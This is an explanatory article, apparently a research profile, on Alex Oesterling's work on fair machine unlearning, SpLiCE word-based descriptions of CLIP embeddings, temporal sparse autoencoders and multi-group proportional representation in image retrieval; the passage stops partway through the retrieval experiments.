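# Alex Oesterling on interpretable concept embeddings and regulatable machine learning

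## Who Oesterling is, and the 2023 work on deleting data without making a model less fair

Alex Oesterling is a PhD researcher at Harvard University's engineering school who works on machine learning that outsiders can check against legal and ethical rules. Their papers cover deleting personal data from trained models, describing in words what a model has encoded about an image, measuring how well image search represents different groups of people, and turning policy documents into technical checks. Nearly all of this work is joint, and the Harvard professors Flavio Calmon and Himabindu Lakkaraju are recurring co-authors. Calmon became Thomas D. Cabot Associate Professor of Electrical Engineering in January 2025, according to the Information Theory Lab's *News* page. Lakkaraju holds appointments in the Business School and in computer science, and lists "trustworthy and regulatable AI" as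 a research area. Both co-authored *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, a November 2025 paper on language models by Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), which lists Oesterling at the engineering school. Oesterling was a student organizer of RegML (2024), a workshop on machine learning and regulation. *Fair Machine Unlearning*, by Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2023), acknowledges support from a National Science Foundation Graduate Research Fellowship, a US government award for doctoral students.

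### Background

Regulatable machine learning is built and documented so that outsiders can check whether it meets legal or policy requirements. The check is an audit, a structured examination of a model or dataset against stated requirements, by its developer or someone else. In *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, Shen, Brown and colleagues (2023) address what they call the technical half of regulating AI, while governing bodies decide which values to write into the rules.

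The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding set of five principles that the White House science office issued in October 2022, includes protection against algorithmic discrimination. An auditor cannot test a model against that principle without a definition of what to measure. Definitions of group fairness compare a statistic across predefined groups, and a model can meet one while failing another. Suppose 60% of applicants in one group would repay a loan and 30% in another, and a lender's model predicts repayment perfectly, so it approves 60% of the first group and 30% of the second. The model fails demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates, by 30 percentage points. It still satisfies equalized odds, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, because in both groups it approves everyone who would repay and no one who wouldn't.

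Other questions an auditor might ask have no such formula. Whether a model used a person's clothing to guess their job, for instance, depends on what the model computes internally. Interpretability, as Bhalla and colleagues define it, is the attempt to answer such questions by translating a model's internal representations into concepts that people can understand. These representations are often embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent an image or a text but mean nothing to a human reader. CLIP, a model important to Oesterling's later work, places images and texts in one embedding space, so that a photograph of a dog lies close to the words "a photo of a dog".

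Oesterling's 2023 paper is about whether one simple model can satisfy two principles that each already had a mathematical definition. It does not require embeddings.

### The right to deletion and the cost of retraining

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and section 1798.105 of the California Consumer Privacy Act let people request the deletion of their personal data. Oesterling and colleagues interpret this right as covering both the databases that hold the data and the models trained on it. The obvious way to comply is to delete the person's record and retrain the model from scratch, but doing this for every request is prohibitively expensive for a company with a large model or a small budget.

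Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been used, with less computation than full retraining. One method, SISA, which Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in 2020, splits the data into shards and trains a separate model on each, so a deletion requires retraining only the affected part of the ensemble. Another, from Chuan Guo and colleagues in the same year, applies a single mathematical correction to the parameters of a linear model, which only approximates the result of retraining.

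By 2023 there was evidence that unlearning could harm fairness. Oesterling and colleagues cite an empirical study by Dawen Zhang and colleagues in which unlearning increased disparity between groups, and one by Korbinian Koch and Marcus Soll in which SISA worked but to the detriment of minority classes. The Oesterling paper, posted in July 2023 and published at AISTATS in 2024, offered the first method to unlearn data and preserve fairness with a guarantee.

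The obstacle was the form of the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Guo's method, like most fast ones, relies on a loss that is a sum of one term per person, each depending only on that person's record. Deleting someone removes one term, and the gradient of that term (the direction and strength of its pull on the parameters) gives the correction. A fairness penalty instead compares each person's record with many records from the other group, so deleting one person changes all of those comparisons.

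### How fair unlearning works

The setting is binary classification. Each person has a record x and a true label y that is 0 or 1, and belongs to group a or group b. The model is logistic regression, which multiplies the record by a vector of parameters θ to get a score ⟨x, θ⟩ and converts it to a probability.

To the usual logistic loss, Oesterling and colleagues add a penalty that Richard Berk and colleagues introduced in 2017:

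L_fair = [ (1 / (n_a n_b)) Σ_i Σ_j 1[y_i = y_j] (⟨x_i, θ⟩ − ⟨x_j, θ⟩) ]²

The index i runs over the n_a people in group a, and j over the n_b people in group b. The indicator 1[y_i = y_j] equals 1 when the two people have the same true label and 0 otherwise, so the penalty adds up the score differences between people in the two groups who share a label, then squares the total. Training minimizes the sum of the average logistic loss, a small term of strength λ that discourages large parameters, and γ times this penalty, so raising γ makes the model fairer.

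The scores are linear in θ, so the whole bracket is too, and its square is convex, which means any local minimum is also a global minimum. Oesterling and his coauthors chose this penalty for that reason, since many other fairness penalties are not convex. However, because the square sits outside the sum, a gap favoring group a among people labeled 1 can cancel a gap favoring group b among people labeled 0. The penalty therefore encourages equalized odds but does not measure it.

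The next step rewrites the penalty so that one person's contribution can be subtracted. Squaring a sum produces a sum of products, so the squared double sum becomes a single sum over quadruples (i, j, k, l), with i and k from group a and j and l from group b. With three people in group a and two in group b, there are 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 quadruples. Removing one person from group a leaves 16. The deleted person's contribution to the penalty consists of the terms for the other 20 quadruples and the change in the averaging factor in front of the sum.

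Let Δ stand for the difference between the gradient of the loss on the full data and the gradient on the remaining data, with both losses written as totals over the people in them. The update is then

θ_new = θ_old + H⁻¹Δ

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss on the remaining data curves around the old parameters. This is one step of Newton's method. At the old parameters the gradient on the full data is zero, since training stopped at the bottom of the valley. The gradient on the remaining data must therefore equal −Δ, and Newton's method subtracts H⁻¹ times the gradient. On a purely quadratic loss a single step lands exactly at the new minimum. The fairness penalty is quadratic, so whatever error remains comes from the logistic part, whose curvature changes a little between the old parameters and the new ones.

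That small error could still reveal information about the person whose data was deleted. The last part of the method hides the error by adding a random term bᵀθ to the loss during training, with b drawn from a Gaussian distribution. This noise shifts the minimum by a random amount, and if it is large enough compared with the error, an observer cannot tell an unlearned model from a retrained one.

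### What the guarantees cover

"Cannot tell" has a precise meaning here, called (ε, δ)-indistinguishability. For every set S of possible models,

Pr[unlearned model ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model ∈ S] + δ

and the same inequality holds with the two models exchanged. Take ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001. If retraining would produce a model with some property 20% of the time, unlearning produces one at most about 22.1% of the time. Smaller values of ε and δ mean better forgetting.

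The paper's first theorem bounds the gradient that remains after the Newton step and gives the amount of noise that is enough to mask it. If the bound is ε′ and the noise has scale kε′/ε, then δ = 1.5 exp(−k²/2). The authors use δ = 0.0001 throughout, which makes k about 4.4.

One constant in this theorem needs correcting. The proof includes only those vanished quadruples in which the deleted person fills both of the slots for group a. In the example above, that gives 4 quadruples, but 20 vanish. When the groups are of comparable size, the corrected bound for a single deletion still shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of records, so the theorem's main conclusion still holds with a larger constant.

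The second theorem concerns fairness. Oesterling and colleagues measure departures from equalized odds with the absolute equalized odds difference (AEOD), which averages the gaps between two groups in true positive rate and false positive rate. If the true positive rates are 0.80 and 0.70 and the false positive rates are 0.20 and 0.10, the AEOD is (0.10 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.10. A model with a true positive gap of 0.20 and no false positive gap would have the same AEOD.

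According to the theorem, the unlearned model's AEOD exceeds the retrained model's by at most an amount that shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. The reason is that each model divides the space of records with a flat boundary. If the two parameter vectors are close, so are the boundaries, and only records in the thin slice between them receive different decisions. As long as records are not concentrated in that slice, few decisions change, so each group's error rates barely change.

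The theorem's guarantee is weak at realistic dataset sizes. The paper's bound on the distance between the two parameter vectors contains 1/λ³, and λ is 0.0001 for two of its three datasets. With 10,000 records, even the part of the formula unrelated to fairness allows a distance of about 10,000, which is too large to rule anything out. For the third dataset λ is 0.01, and the same calculation gives a useful 0.01. The no-crowding assumption is also strong, since records built from yes-or-no fields cluster on a limited number of points. The theorem gives a reason to expect fairness to carry over, but the evidence that it does so on real data comes from the experiments.

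The forgetting guarantee is stronger, because Oesterling and his coauthors also adapt a tighter, data-dependent bound from Guo and colleagues and use whichever bound is lower. They report realistic values of ε at noise levels that leave accuracy intact. As is common in this literature, they rely on the proof and do not attack their own models to check whether a deleted record leaves a trace.

### The experiments

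The three datasets are standard in fairness research. COMPAS holds records of criminal defendants and is used to predict reoffending. Adult is a large dataset used to predict a person's income bracket. The High School Longitudinal Study (HSLS) contains survey answers from US students and parents and is used to predict an academic outcome. Race is the group attribute in all three. The authors ran every experiment five times.

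They compared their method with three others designed for the ordinary loss: Guo's Newton step, SISA, and PRU, which approximates the Newton step with less computation. They also retrained the model from scratch, once with the ordinary loss and once with the fair one. The fair retraining is the target, because unlearning is meant to match what retraining would have produced.

After random deletions of between 1% and 20% of the training set, fair unlearning closely matched fair retraining. Its AEOD was well below that of every baseline on COMPAS, and results were similar on the other two datasets. Guo's method matched ordinary retraining just as closely, often exactly, so it also reproduced the ordinary model's unfairness. PRU and SISA varied a lot from run to run and sometimes left a larger disparity than retraining did.

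Random deletion is the easy case because it keeps the proportions of the groups roughly the same, whereas real requests might change them. If members of a minority ask for deletion more often, the model may get worse for those who remain in the data, which gives them a reason to request deletion too. Oesterling and his coauthors therefore also tested deleting data only from the minority group, and then only from the majority.

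When deleting records from the minority group, they stopped at 10% of the dataset. The minority makes up only 10% of Adult, so this limit meant deleting the whole group, and performance dropped sharply near it. On COMPAS and HSLS, fair unlearning matched fair retraining and largely beat the baselines. On Adult, the ordinary methods became fairer as minority records were deleted, perhaps because some of those records were outliers, but fair unlearning still had the lower AEOD at every point. At 10%, the results of both fair methods varied widely between runs, because a penalty that compares two groups needs enough people in each to estimate the gap, and too few minority records remained. The method is therefore least reliable where a regulator would most want it to work. When the deletions came from the majority, it did well on all three datasets.

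Oesterling and colleagues show the fairness results as curves and give exact figures for accuracy. The table lists test accuracy at the largest deletion in each setting.

| Deletion | Dataset | Ordinary retraining | Fair retraining | Fair unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, at random | COMPAS | 0.654 | 0.642 | 0.642 |
| | Adult | 0.817 | 0.819 | 0.819 |
| | HSLS | 0.724 | 0.713 | 0.713 |
| 10%, from the minority | COMPAS | 0.652 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
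| | Adult | 0.822 | 0.816 | 0.816 |
| | HSLS | 0.730 | 0.713 | 0.721 |
| 20%, from the majority | COMPAS | 0.652 | 0.653 | 0.653 |
| | Adult | 0.814 | 0.813 | 0.814 |
| | HSLS | 0.736 | 0.725 | 0.725 |

Fair unlearning is at most 1.2 percentage points less accurate than ordinary retraining, and in three rows of the table it is more accurate. Its accuracy almost exactly matches that of fair retraining except on HSLS with minority deletions, where the unlearned model is 0.8 points more accurate. Even though the accuracy is higher, this difference is a shortcoming because the goal is to match the result of retraining.

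Oesterling and his coauthors report that unlearning was 2 to 20 times faster than retraining. Unlearning 5% of the Adult dataset took 8.8 seconds, after about 6 seconds of preparation to invert the Hessian, while retraining took 36.8 seconds. Retraining is already quick at this scale, so the economic case for unlearning rests on much larger models.

### Trade-offs and limits

Improving either fairness or forgetting can reduce accuracy. Raising γ makes the model fairer but, past some point, less accurate. Adding noise lowers ε, which improves forgetting, but also moves the parameters away from their best values. In these experiments, both goals could be met without losing too much accuracy. An organization that must keep accuracy above a fixed level may not be able to meet both, and would then have to give up some fairness to forget more thoroughly, or the reverse. This is one of the conflicts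 between principles that Oesterling and co-authors listed in a later policy paper. The method quantifies both fairness and forgetting but does not determine how to balance them.

The results also depend on the fairness measure. Small changes to the indicator in the penalty adapt it to demographic parity or to equality of opportunity, which compares only true positive rates. Oesterling and his coauthors report similar results for both. They also checked the accuracy gap between groups, which the penalty does not target. Those results varied more, and the fair methods sometimes did worse than the ordinary ones. A model that satisfies equalized odds could therefore fail an audit that requires equal accuracy.

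The main analysis covers two labels and two groups, so it does not directly address people who belong to several groups at once. Oesterling and his coauthors name finer-grained definitions of fairness as future work. A more serious restriction is that the proof requires a convex loss, one with a single valley, which logistic regression has and a deep neural network does not. A partial workaround, taken from Guo and colleagues, is to train the body of a network with differential privacy, which uses noise to limit the influence of any one record, and apply unlearning only to the final linear layer. This helps an organization that planned for deletion before training the network, but not one with a large model already trained in the usual way, and large models take the most compute to retrain. Lakkaraju went on to study unlearning for language models with Martin Pawelczyk and Seth Neel in *In-context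 Unlearning* (2024), while Oesterling's next papers with Lakkaraju and Calmon turned to explaining what large models represent.

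## SpLiCE: describing image embeddings in words (2024), and the sequel for language models (2025)

An auditor can check equalized odds from a model's decisions and people's records, but has to read the model's embedding of a photograph to learn what information the model extracted from it. A typical CLIP embedding is a list of 512 unlabeled numbers. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to turn those numbers into a short list of weighted words. For photographs of curly-coated retrievers, the list includes "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". The paper was posted in February 2024 and published at NeurIPS that year. Oesterling and Usha Bhalla, also at Harvard, contributed equally, and a coin flip decided the order of their names.

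SpLiCE is a sparse decomposition, which means it expresses an embedding as a weighted sum of only a few entries from a large list. It needs no training or labeled images and works on an existing CLIP model.

### From an embedding to a list of words

To build the list, called the concept vocabulary, Bhalla and colleagues started with the captions of LAION-400M, the image collection behind most versions of CLIP. They removed captions marked as unsafe for work, then took the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases from the rest. They also removed near-duplicates, meaning concepts whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.9. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

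CLIP's text encoder turns each concept into an embedding, but adding these embeddings together cannot yet reproduce an image's embedding. Image embeddings occupy one narrow cone of the space and text embeddings another, and a sum of text embeddings with positive weights stays inside the text cone. Two random images have a similarity of about 0.3, while a random image and a random caption have a similarity near zero. Bhalla and colleagues therefore subtract the average image embedding from every image embedding and the average concept embedding from every concept embedding, then rescale each result to length 1. To see what subtracting the image average removes, they decomposed that average and got words such as "flickr" and "posed", which describe photographs in general.

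Let z be the centered image embedding, C the matrix whose columns are the centered concepts, and w the list of weights. SpLiCE solves

min over w ≥ 0 of ‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ Σ w_i

which is a lasso with non-negative weights. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, and the second charges 2λ for every unit of weight, so a concept enters only if it reduces the error by more than it costs. With λ at about 0.2 to 0.3, most images keep 5 to 20 concepts.

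When the concepts are orthonormal (perpendicular to each other and of length 1), each concept's weight in the solution is max(a − λ, 0), where a is the match between the image and the concept (their dot product). With λ = 0.2, matches of 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.3 give weights of 0.5, 0.2, 0 and 0. The penalty shrinks the two strong matches and removes the weak one, and the ban on negative weights removes the negative one.

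Fifteen thousand concepts cannot all be perpendicular in 512 dimensions, so some overlap, and the weight given to one can reduce the weight given to another. Suppose "swimwear" matches an image at 0.7, "bikini" matches it at 0.55, and the two concepts have a similarity of 0.8. "Swimwear" gets a weight of 0.5, as before. "Bikini" would get 0.35 on its own, but it gets 0 because "swimwear" already accounts for most of what it would add. A concept with a weight of 0 may therefore still be present in the embedding.

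SpLiCE rebuilds a CLIP embedding from the weights by computing Cw, adding back the average image embedding and rescaling the result to length 1. The rebuilt embedding can then replace the original in any task.

Both restrictions on the weights are meant to make the explanations easier to understand. Bhalla and colleagues cite research in which people best understood explanations with fewer than 32 concepts. Negative weights would be hard to interpret because a concept like "tiger" has no clear opposite. CLIP's embeddings of opposites don't point in opposite directions either. The average similarity after centering was 0.14 across 71 pairs of antonyms and 0.61 between a concept and the same concept with "not" in front, while true opposites would score −1.

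### When such a description can exist

Four conditions are sufficient, according to Bhalla and colleagues:

1. Each image involves only a few of all possible concepts.
2. CLIP encodes those concepts and ignores everything else, such as camera orientation and lighting.
3. CLIP is linear in concepts, so the embedding of a scene is the weighted sum of the embeddings of what it contains.
4. The image encoder and the text encoder give the same embedding for the same concept.

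Their proof also assumes that a single word has the same embedding as the concept it names. They don't claim that any of these conditions holds exactly, and they call linearity the most critical one.

They tested linearity by placing two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image and fitting the combined embedding as a weighted sum of the pictures' separate embeddings. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, the weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, close to an even split, and the fitted sum had a similarity of 0.76 to the true embedding. This supports linearity only roughly, because that similarity leaves about 42% of the embedding's squared length unexplained. Two separate pictures are also an easier case than two properties of one object, such as "wet" and "dog".

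### The experiments

The main test was zero-shot classification, in which CLIP assigns an image to the class whose description, such as "A photo of a camel", lies closest to it. Bhalla and colleagues replaced the original embeddings with ones rebuilt from varying numbers of concepts. With 20 to 35 concepts, accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.86 on the Caltech101 dataset, from 0.67 to 0.66 on SUN397 and from 0.92 to 0.83 on VOC2007, and it stayed at 0.96 on STL10. With about 512 concepts, the rebuilt embeddings matched CLIP on three other datasets, but an explanation that long is too long to be readable. Vocabularies of random vectors, or of vectors learned from images or captions, gave lower accuracy than a concept vocabulary of the same size.

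A user study compared SpLiCE with label-free concept bottleneck models and IP-OMP, which both build explanations for a specific classification task. Participants saw 20 random ImageNet images, each with the top six concepts from two of the methods. They rated SpLiCE significantly higher for relevance to the image and for informativeness. Bhalla and colleagues don't report how many people took part. They used only images that the model had classified correctly, so the study doesn't show whether the explanations help someone spot a mistake.

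The clearest result for auditing came from CIFAR100, a widely used dataset of small labeled images. The ten strongest concepts for the class "woman" included "bra" and "swimwear", while the only clothing concepts in the top 50 for "man" were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". Bhalla and colleagues then looked through the 600 images of women and found at least 70 in which the women were wearing bikinis or underclothes, or were partly undressed. A classifier trained on this data could learn a spurious correlation, treating swimwear as evidence that a person is a woman.

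"Doll" was the seventh most common concept for ImageNet's "kimono" class, yet every image showed a real person. The association came from CLIP or its training captions. Because a word in the list may describe either the data or the model's bias, someone has to look at the images to tell which.

SpLiCE also allows concept editing, in which a user sets a concept's weight to zero so that the classifier doesn't use it. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, Bhalla and colleagues removed "glasses" and "eyewear". On Waterbirds, whose training data mostly shows landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, they removed "bamboo", "hiking" and forest-related concepts. The trained classifiers in the table are linear models that take the concept weights as input.

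| Classifier | Accuracy on | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, CelebA | Glasses | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| | Gender | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Trained, CelebA | Glasses | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| | Gender | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Trained, Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| | Landbirds on land | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The Waterbirds edit raised accuracy on the worst group by 12 points and barely lowered it on the landbirds, but a 37-point gap between the two remained.

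### How far an auditor can rely on it

There is good evidence for using the word list to audit a dataset. A person can use it to decide where to look, and checking a wrong word wastes only a few minutes. Auditing a model is harder, because the auditor may clear the model when a troubling word is missing from the list.

The SpLiCE paper itself reports the main reason for doubt, which is that the rebuilt embeddings do well at classification but have low cosine similarity to the originals, often no higher than with a random vocabulary. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the low similarity to non-semantic content, which CLIP encodes and SpLiCE leaves out by design. That is plausible, but classification accuracy can't confirm it, because accuracy depends only on how an image compares with the class descriptions. The omitted content could still include something that another classifier would use.

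The part of an embedding that SpLiCE drops isn't necessarily harmless, even if it is non-semantic. The paper's examples of non-semantic content are camera orientation and lighting, which can differ between groups of people if the photographs come from different places. The line between semantic and non-semantic content is also blurry, since some of the paper's decompositions contain "macro shot" and "blackandwhite bw". An auditor could subtract the rebuilt embedding from the original and train a classifier to predict race or gender from what is left. If the classifier succeeded, the description would have missed something that matters. The SpLiCE experiments don't include this test.

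A developer can mostly avoid this problem by deploying the sparse version in place of CLIP's embedding, which Bhalla and colleagues also suggest. Later stages then never receive the dropped content, but accuracy is lower. When SpLiCE only describes a system that runs on the original embeddings, it is a post hoc explanation and may not be faithful.

An independent comparison found a large loss of accuracy. In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) measured ImageNet accuracy of 61.9% for CLIP and 42.9% for SpLiCE. SpLiCE scored 51.3 out of 100 on faithfulness, a measure of how well the rebuilt embeddings preserve the original predictions. Their own method, GRACE, reached 48.0% accuracy and 60.2 for faithfulness. GRACE learns one mapping for all images, while SpLiCE solves a new problem for each. The comparison somewhat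 favors GRACE, since they trained it on ImageNet with words from ImageNet captions, while SpLiCE used its general vocabulary. SpLiCE is also known to do poorly on ImageNet because many of the classes are species, such as the red-breasted merganser, that one or two common words can't describe. Even so, an auditor shouldn't assume that SpLiCE keeps CLIP's accuracy on a new task.

Peirone and colleagues also argue that solving for each image separately puts too much weight on a few concepts. When they deleted one concept from the description of a video, its measured similarity to a related video dropped sharply, though they show this for only one pair. In a broader test, they predicted the type of activity in a video from the concept weights. SpLiCE's weights gave better predictions than GRACE's (a mean average precision of 86.1 against 72.5), but the classifier needed about 633 concepts with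 SpLiCE and 28 with GRACE.

The accuracy of 0.69 for glasses doesn't show that the concept is gone. If half the faces in the test wore glasses, guessing would score 0.50, so much of the information would remain. If 7% did, always answering "no glasses" would score 0.93, higher than unedited CLIP's 0.91, and accuracy would be of very little use. Bhalla and colleagues don't report the proportion who wore glasses. Separate error rates for people with and without glasses would show how the edit affected this classifier. Testing whether the information is gone would require training a new classifier on the edited weights, since related words such as "sunglasses" might still indicate glasses.

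A fixed vocabulary also limits what SpLiCE can report. Most of the concepts it activates are nouns, perhaps because a noun like "lemon" already covers "yellow" and "fruit". A weighted list of words also can't record who is doing what to whom. The filter for unsafe captions may create a more awkward gap. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) edited CLIP's weights to make it less sensitive to unsafe content. CLIP must therefore encode such content, but a vocabulary drawn from filtered captions may have few words for it. "Swimwear" survived the filter, but an auditor looking for pornographic associations might first have to extend the vocabulary, which users can do only if they already know what to look for.

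Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, tried to turn this objection into a theorem. They prove that if the vocabulary misses the true concepts by at least δ, the total reconstruction error is at least δ times a number that measures how strongly the weakest true concept appears in the data. The theorem is weaker than it looks because it allows any number of weights, positive or negative. Fifteen thousand concepts almost certainly span all 512 dimensions, so unrestricted weights can reproduce any embedding exactly, which makes δ zero. SpLiCE's error comes mainly from using few weights and no negative ones.

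Zhao and colleagues learned concepts from the embeddings themselves and named them afterwards. With similar numbers of concepts, their method reconstructed the embeddings much more closely than SpLiCE did. Removing background concepts raised zero-shot accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds from 38.1% to 60.7%. SpLiCE's 0.60 came from a trained classifier, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

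Other researchers have applied SpLiCE outside its original setting. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) uses it with a predefined list of concepts on models that encode geographic locations. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) uses it to compare CLIP's text embeddings before and after tuning, but does not test whether editing the concepts changes the model's behavior.

### Temporal Sparse Autoencoders

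SpLiCE depends on CLIP's shared space, where a word's embedding can label part of an image. A language model's internal states have no such labels, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns its own dictionary of features. Its encoder turns the model's internal state at each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the state from the few nonzero ones. A person or another language model then labels the features based on the text that activates them.

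Many learned features turn out to be trivial, such as one for the word "The" at the start of a sentence. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, posted in November 2025, Bhalla and colleagues blame the training, which treats every token as unrelated to the ones around it. The subject of a passage usually stays the same from one token to the next, while grammar changes constantly. They therefore reserve 20% of the features for high-level content and train the autoencoder with the loss

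L = L_H + L_L + α L_contr

L_H is the error from reconstructing the state with only the high-level features, and L_L is the error from reconstructing it with all the features, so training pushes the remaining 80% to capture what the high-level features miss. Each training batch contains many pairs of adjacent tokens, each pair from a different text, and L_contr is low when a token's high-level features resemble its neighbor's more than those of tokens from other texts. For example, in a batch of two pairs, with the loss counted in one direction, a token with a similarity of 0.9 to its neighbor and 0.1 to the other text's token has a loss of 0.37. If the features were the same everywhere, the loss would be 0.69, so the autoencoder can't minimize this loss by keeping its features constant.

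Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues tested the method on two small language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, using about 16,000 features. On Gemma, the method explained 75% of the variance in the model's states, the same as a Matryoshka autoencoder, which has a similar two-part design but no neighbor loss. The high-level features changed less from token to token (0.10 against 0.15 on their measure), and simple classifiers identified a text's subject from them more accurately. When they replaced the contrastive loss on Pythia with a plain penalty on differences between neighbors, accuracy at identifying the subject fell by 7 points. The feature labels didn't become more accurate, with an automated score of 0.83 for both methods on Gemma and a slightly lower score for the new method on Pythia.

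They also used the features to study a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which people chose the less harmful of two answers. As expected, features for crime and violence were more active in the rejected answers, but so were "legal and formal language" and "quotes and speech", because the rejected answers were longer. In the first 1,000 pairs, rejected answers averaged 49.2 tokens and chosen ones 37.8, because people often preferred a short, irrelevant reply to a long, harmful one. A model trained on these choices could learn that short answers are safe. The finding is similar to the one about swimwear in CIFAR100, and the token counts confirm the difference in length without relying on the features.

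They steered Gemma by raising the activation of a chosen feature while the model wrote text. Across 30 features, the temporal ones better balanced bringing in the intended subject with keeping the text coherent. Strong steering with the older features often made the model repeat the same token.

Later work supports part of the idea. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained several autoencoders on a newer 9-billion-parameter model and tested whether their features could match passages from the same document that share few words. The temporal version put the right passage in its top five 64.1% of the time, the best result for any method that encodes one token at a time. An autoencoder that encodes whole passages reached 77.0%. The temporal version did badly at detecting backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning for another. After the researchers removed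 cue words such as "wait", it found fewer than 5% of cases, while their best version found 66%.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) questions the premise that conceptual features vary smoothly across a text, on the grounds that they often fire at scattered points. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) extends the neighbor loss to video and reports that the loss competes with reconstruction for the few features available, a tradeoff that hardly appeared in the original experiments.

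A learned dictionary can pick up patterns that nobody thought to put in a vocabulary, but its labels are guesses made afterwards. In the Anthropic data, the feature with the largest difference between rejected and chosen answers was labeled "varied text concepts", which is too vague to help an auditor. The dictionary can also change from one training run to the next. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, note that small changes in sparsity, size or starting values can produce very different dictionaries that reconstruct equally well. Two auditors who each train an autoencoder on the same model might therefore report different concepts, but they should get the same list if they both run SpLiCE with the same vocabulary and penalty. As a partial check on a learned dictionary, Rocchi and colleagues suggest testing whether a few of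 its features, added together with positive weights, can reproduce concepts that people have already labeled.

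## Measuring whether image search and image generation represent many groups (2024 to 2025)

A SpLiCE description can show that a model associates women with swimwear, but it doesn't measure who appears in search results. In 2015, Matthew Kay and colleagues found that women made up 10% of Google's top 100 image results for "CEO", compared with 28% of chief executives in the United States. A search engine could close that gap by adding only white women, and a separate check on race would miss this if enough of the men were not white.

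Oesterling, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues proposed a measure that can catch such cases, called multi-group proportional representation (MPR), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval* (July 2024; NeurIPS 2024). Earlier methods mostly balanced one or two attributes, such as gender. Counting every combination soon becomes impossible, since 20 yes-or-no attributes produce over a million combinations and a results page might show 50 images.

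### The largest gap

MPR compares the images shown with a reference population:

MPR(C, R, Q) = max over c in C of | (1/k) Σ c(x) − E_Q[c(X)] |

R is the set of k images shown, and the sum runs over them. Q is the reference population, and E_Q is the average over Q. C is a family of functions that each assign a number to every image. If a function c in C is 1 for women from group B and 0 for everyone else, its average is the share of women from group B. In practice, the average over Q comes from a curated dataset of m images.

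Suppose a search returns ten photographs, five of women in group A and five of men in group B. In the reference population, each of the four combinations of gender and group makes up a quarter.

| Function | Share of results | Share of reference | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Group B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Woman from group B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If C contains only the functions for single attributes, MPR is 0. Adding "woman from group B" raises it to 0.25.

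The score therefore depends heavily on the choice of C, and also on how the functions are coded. A linear function is a weighted sum of a person's labels, so it can't single out a combination of them, and its gap in this example is always 0. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, so a tree of depth two can test for gender and then for group. A tree that gives 1 to women from group A and men from group B, and −1 to everyone else, averages 1 over the results and 0 over the reference, so its gap is 1 for the same ten photographs.

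### Computing MPR and choosing the results

A rich family contains too many functions to try one by one, so Oesterling and colleagues turn the search into a regression. They give each image shown a target of 1/k, each reference image a target of −1/m, and every other image in the database a target of 0. They then use least squares to fit a function in C to these targets. Among functions of the same overall size, the best fit is the one with the largest gap, so standard regression software can find it. For linear functions, a formula gives the answer directly.

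Rescaling all the functions to the same size keeps MPR between 0 and 1, but the result is no longer a difference in percentage points. For example, suppose a search of 10,000 images returns 50 results, all men, and the reference set is 10,000 images balanced by gender. If gender is the only label, coded as 1 and −1, the rescaled score is only about 0.05. With a database of 100,000 images, it would be about 0.02, even though the user sees the same 50 men. The paper's graphs avoid this problem by dividing each score by the score of an ordinary search on the same data.

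The reference set also has to be large enough. To estimate MPR within ε for M queries, with probability 1 − δ, Oesterling and colleagues require

m ≥ 32 VC(C)/ε² + log(2M/δ)/ε²

for functions that take the values 1 and −1. VC(C), the VC dimension, is the largest number of images that functions in C can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of 10, 100 queries, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 33,000 reference images. Going from 100 queries to 10,000 adds fewer than 500, while doubling the VC dimension nearly doubles the total. The proof loses a factor of two and a logarithm along the way, and restoring them roughly triples the figure in this example. Oesterling and colleagues describe the bound as conservative, and used 10,000 reference images per query in their own experiments.

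Their retrieval algorithm, MOPR, looks for the k images most similar to the query while keeping the MPR of the set at or below a chosen limit ρ. It starts with the most similar images and uses the regression to find the function with the largest gap. If that gap exceeds ρ, MOPR adds a constraint that limits it and solves a linear program for the most similar images that meet all the constraints so far. The linear program can select fractions of images, so MOPR keeps the k images with the largest fractions and checks for gaps again. Lowering ρ makes the results more representative and usually less similar to the query. The rounding does little harm at moderate values of ρ but can fail at small ones.

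### The search experiments

Oesterling and colleagues retrieved 50 images per query from three datasets of faces: CelebA, UTKFace and Occupations. The main queries were ten jobs, such as "nurse" and "programmer". They compared MOPR with an ordinary search and four methods:

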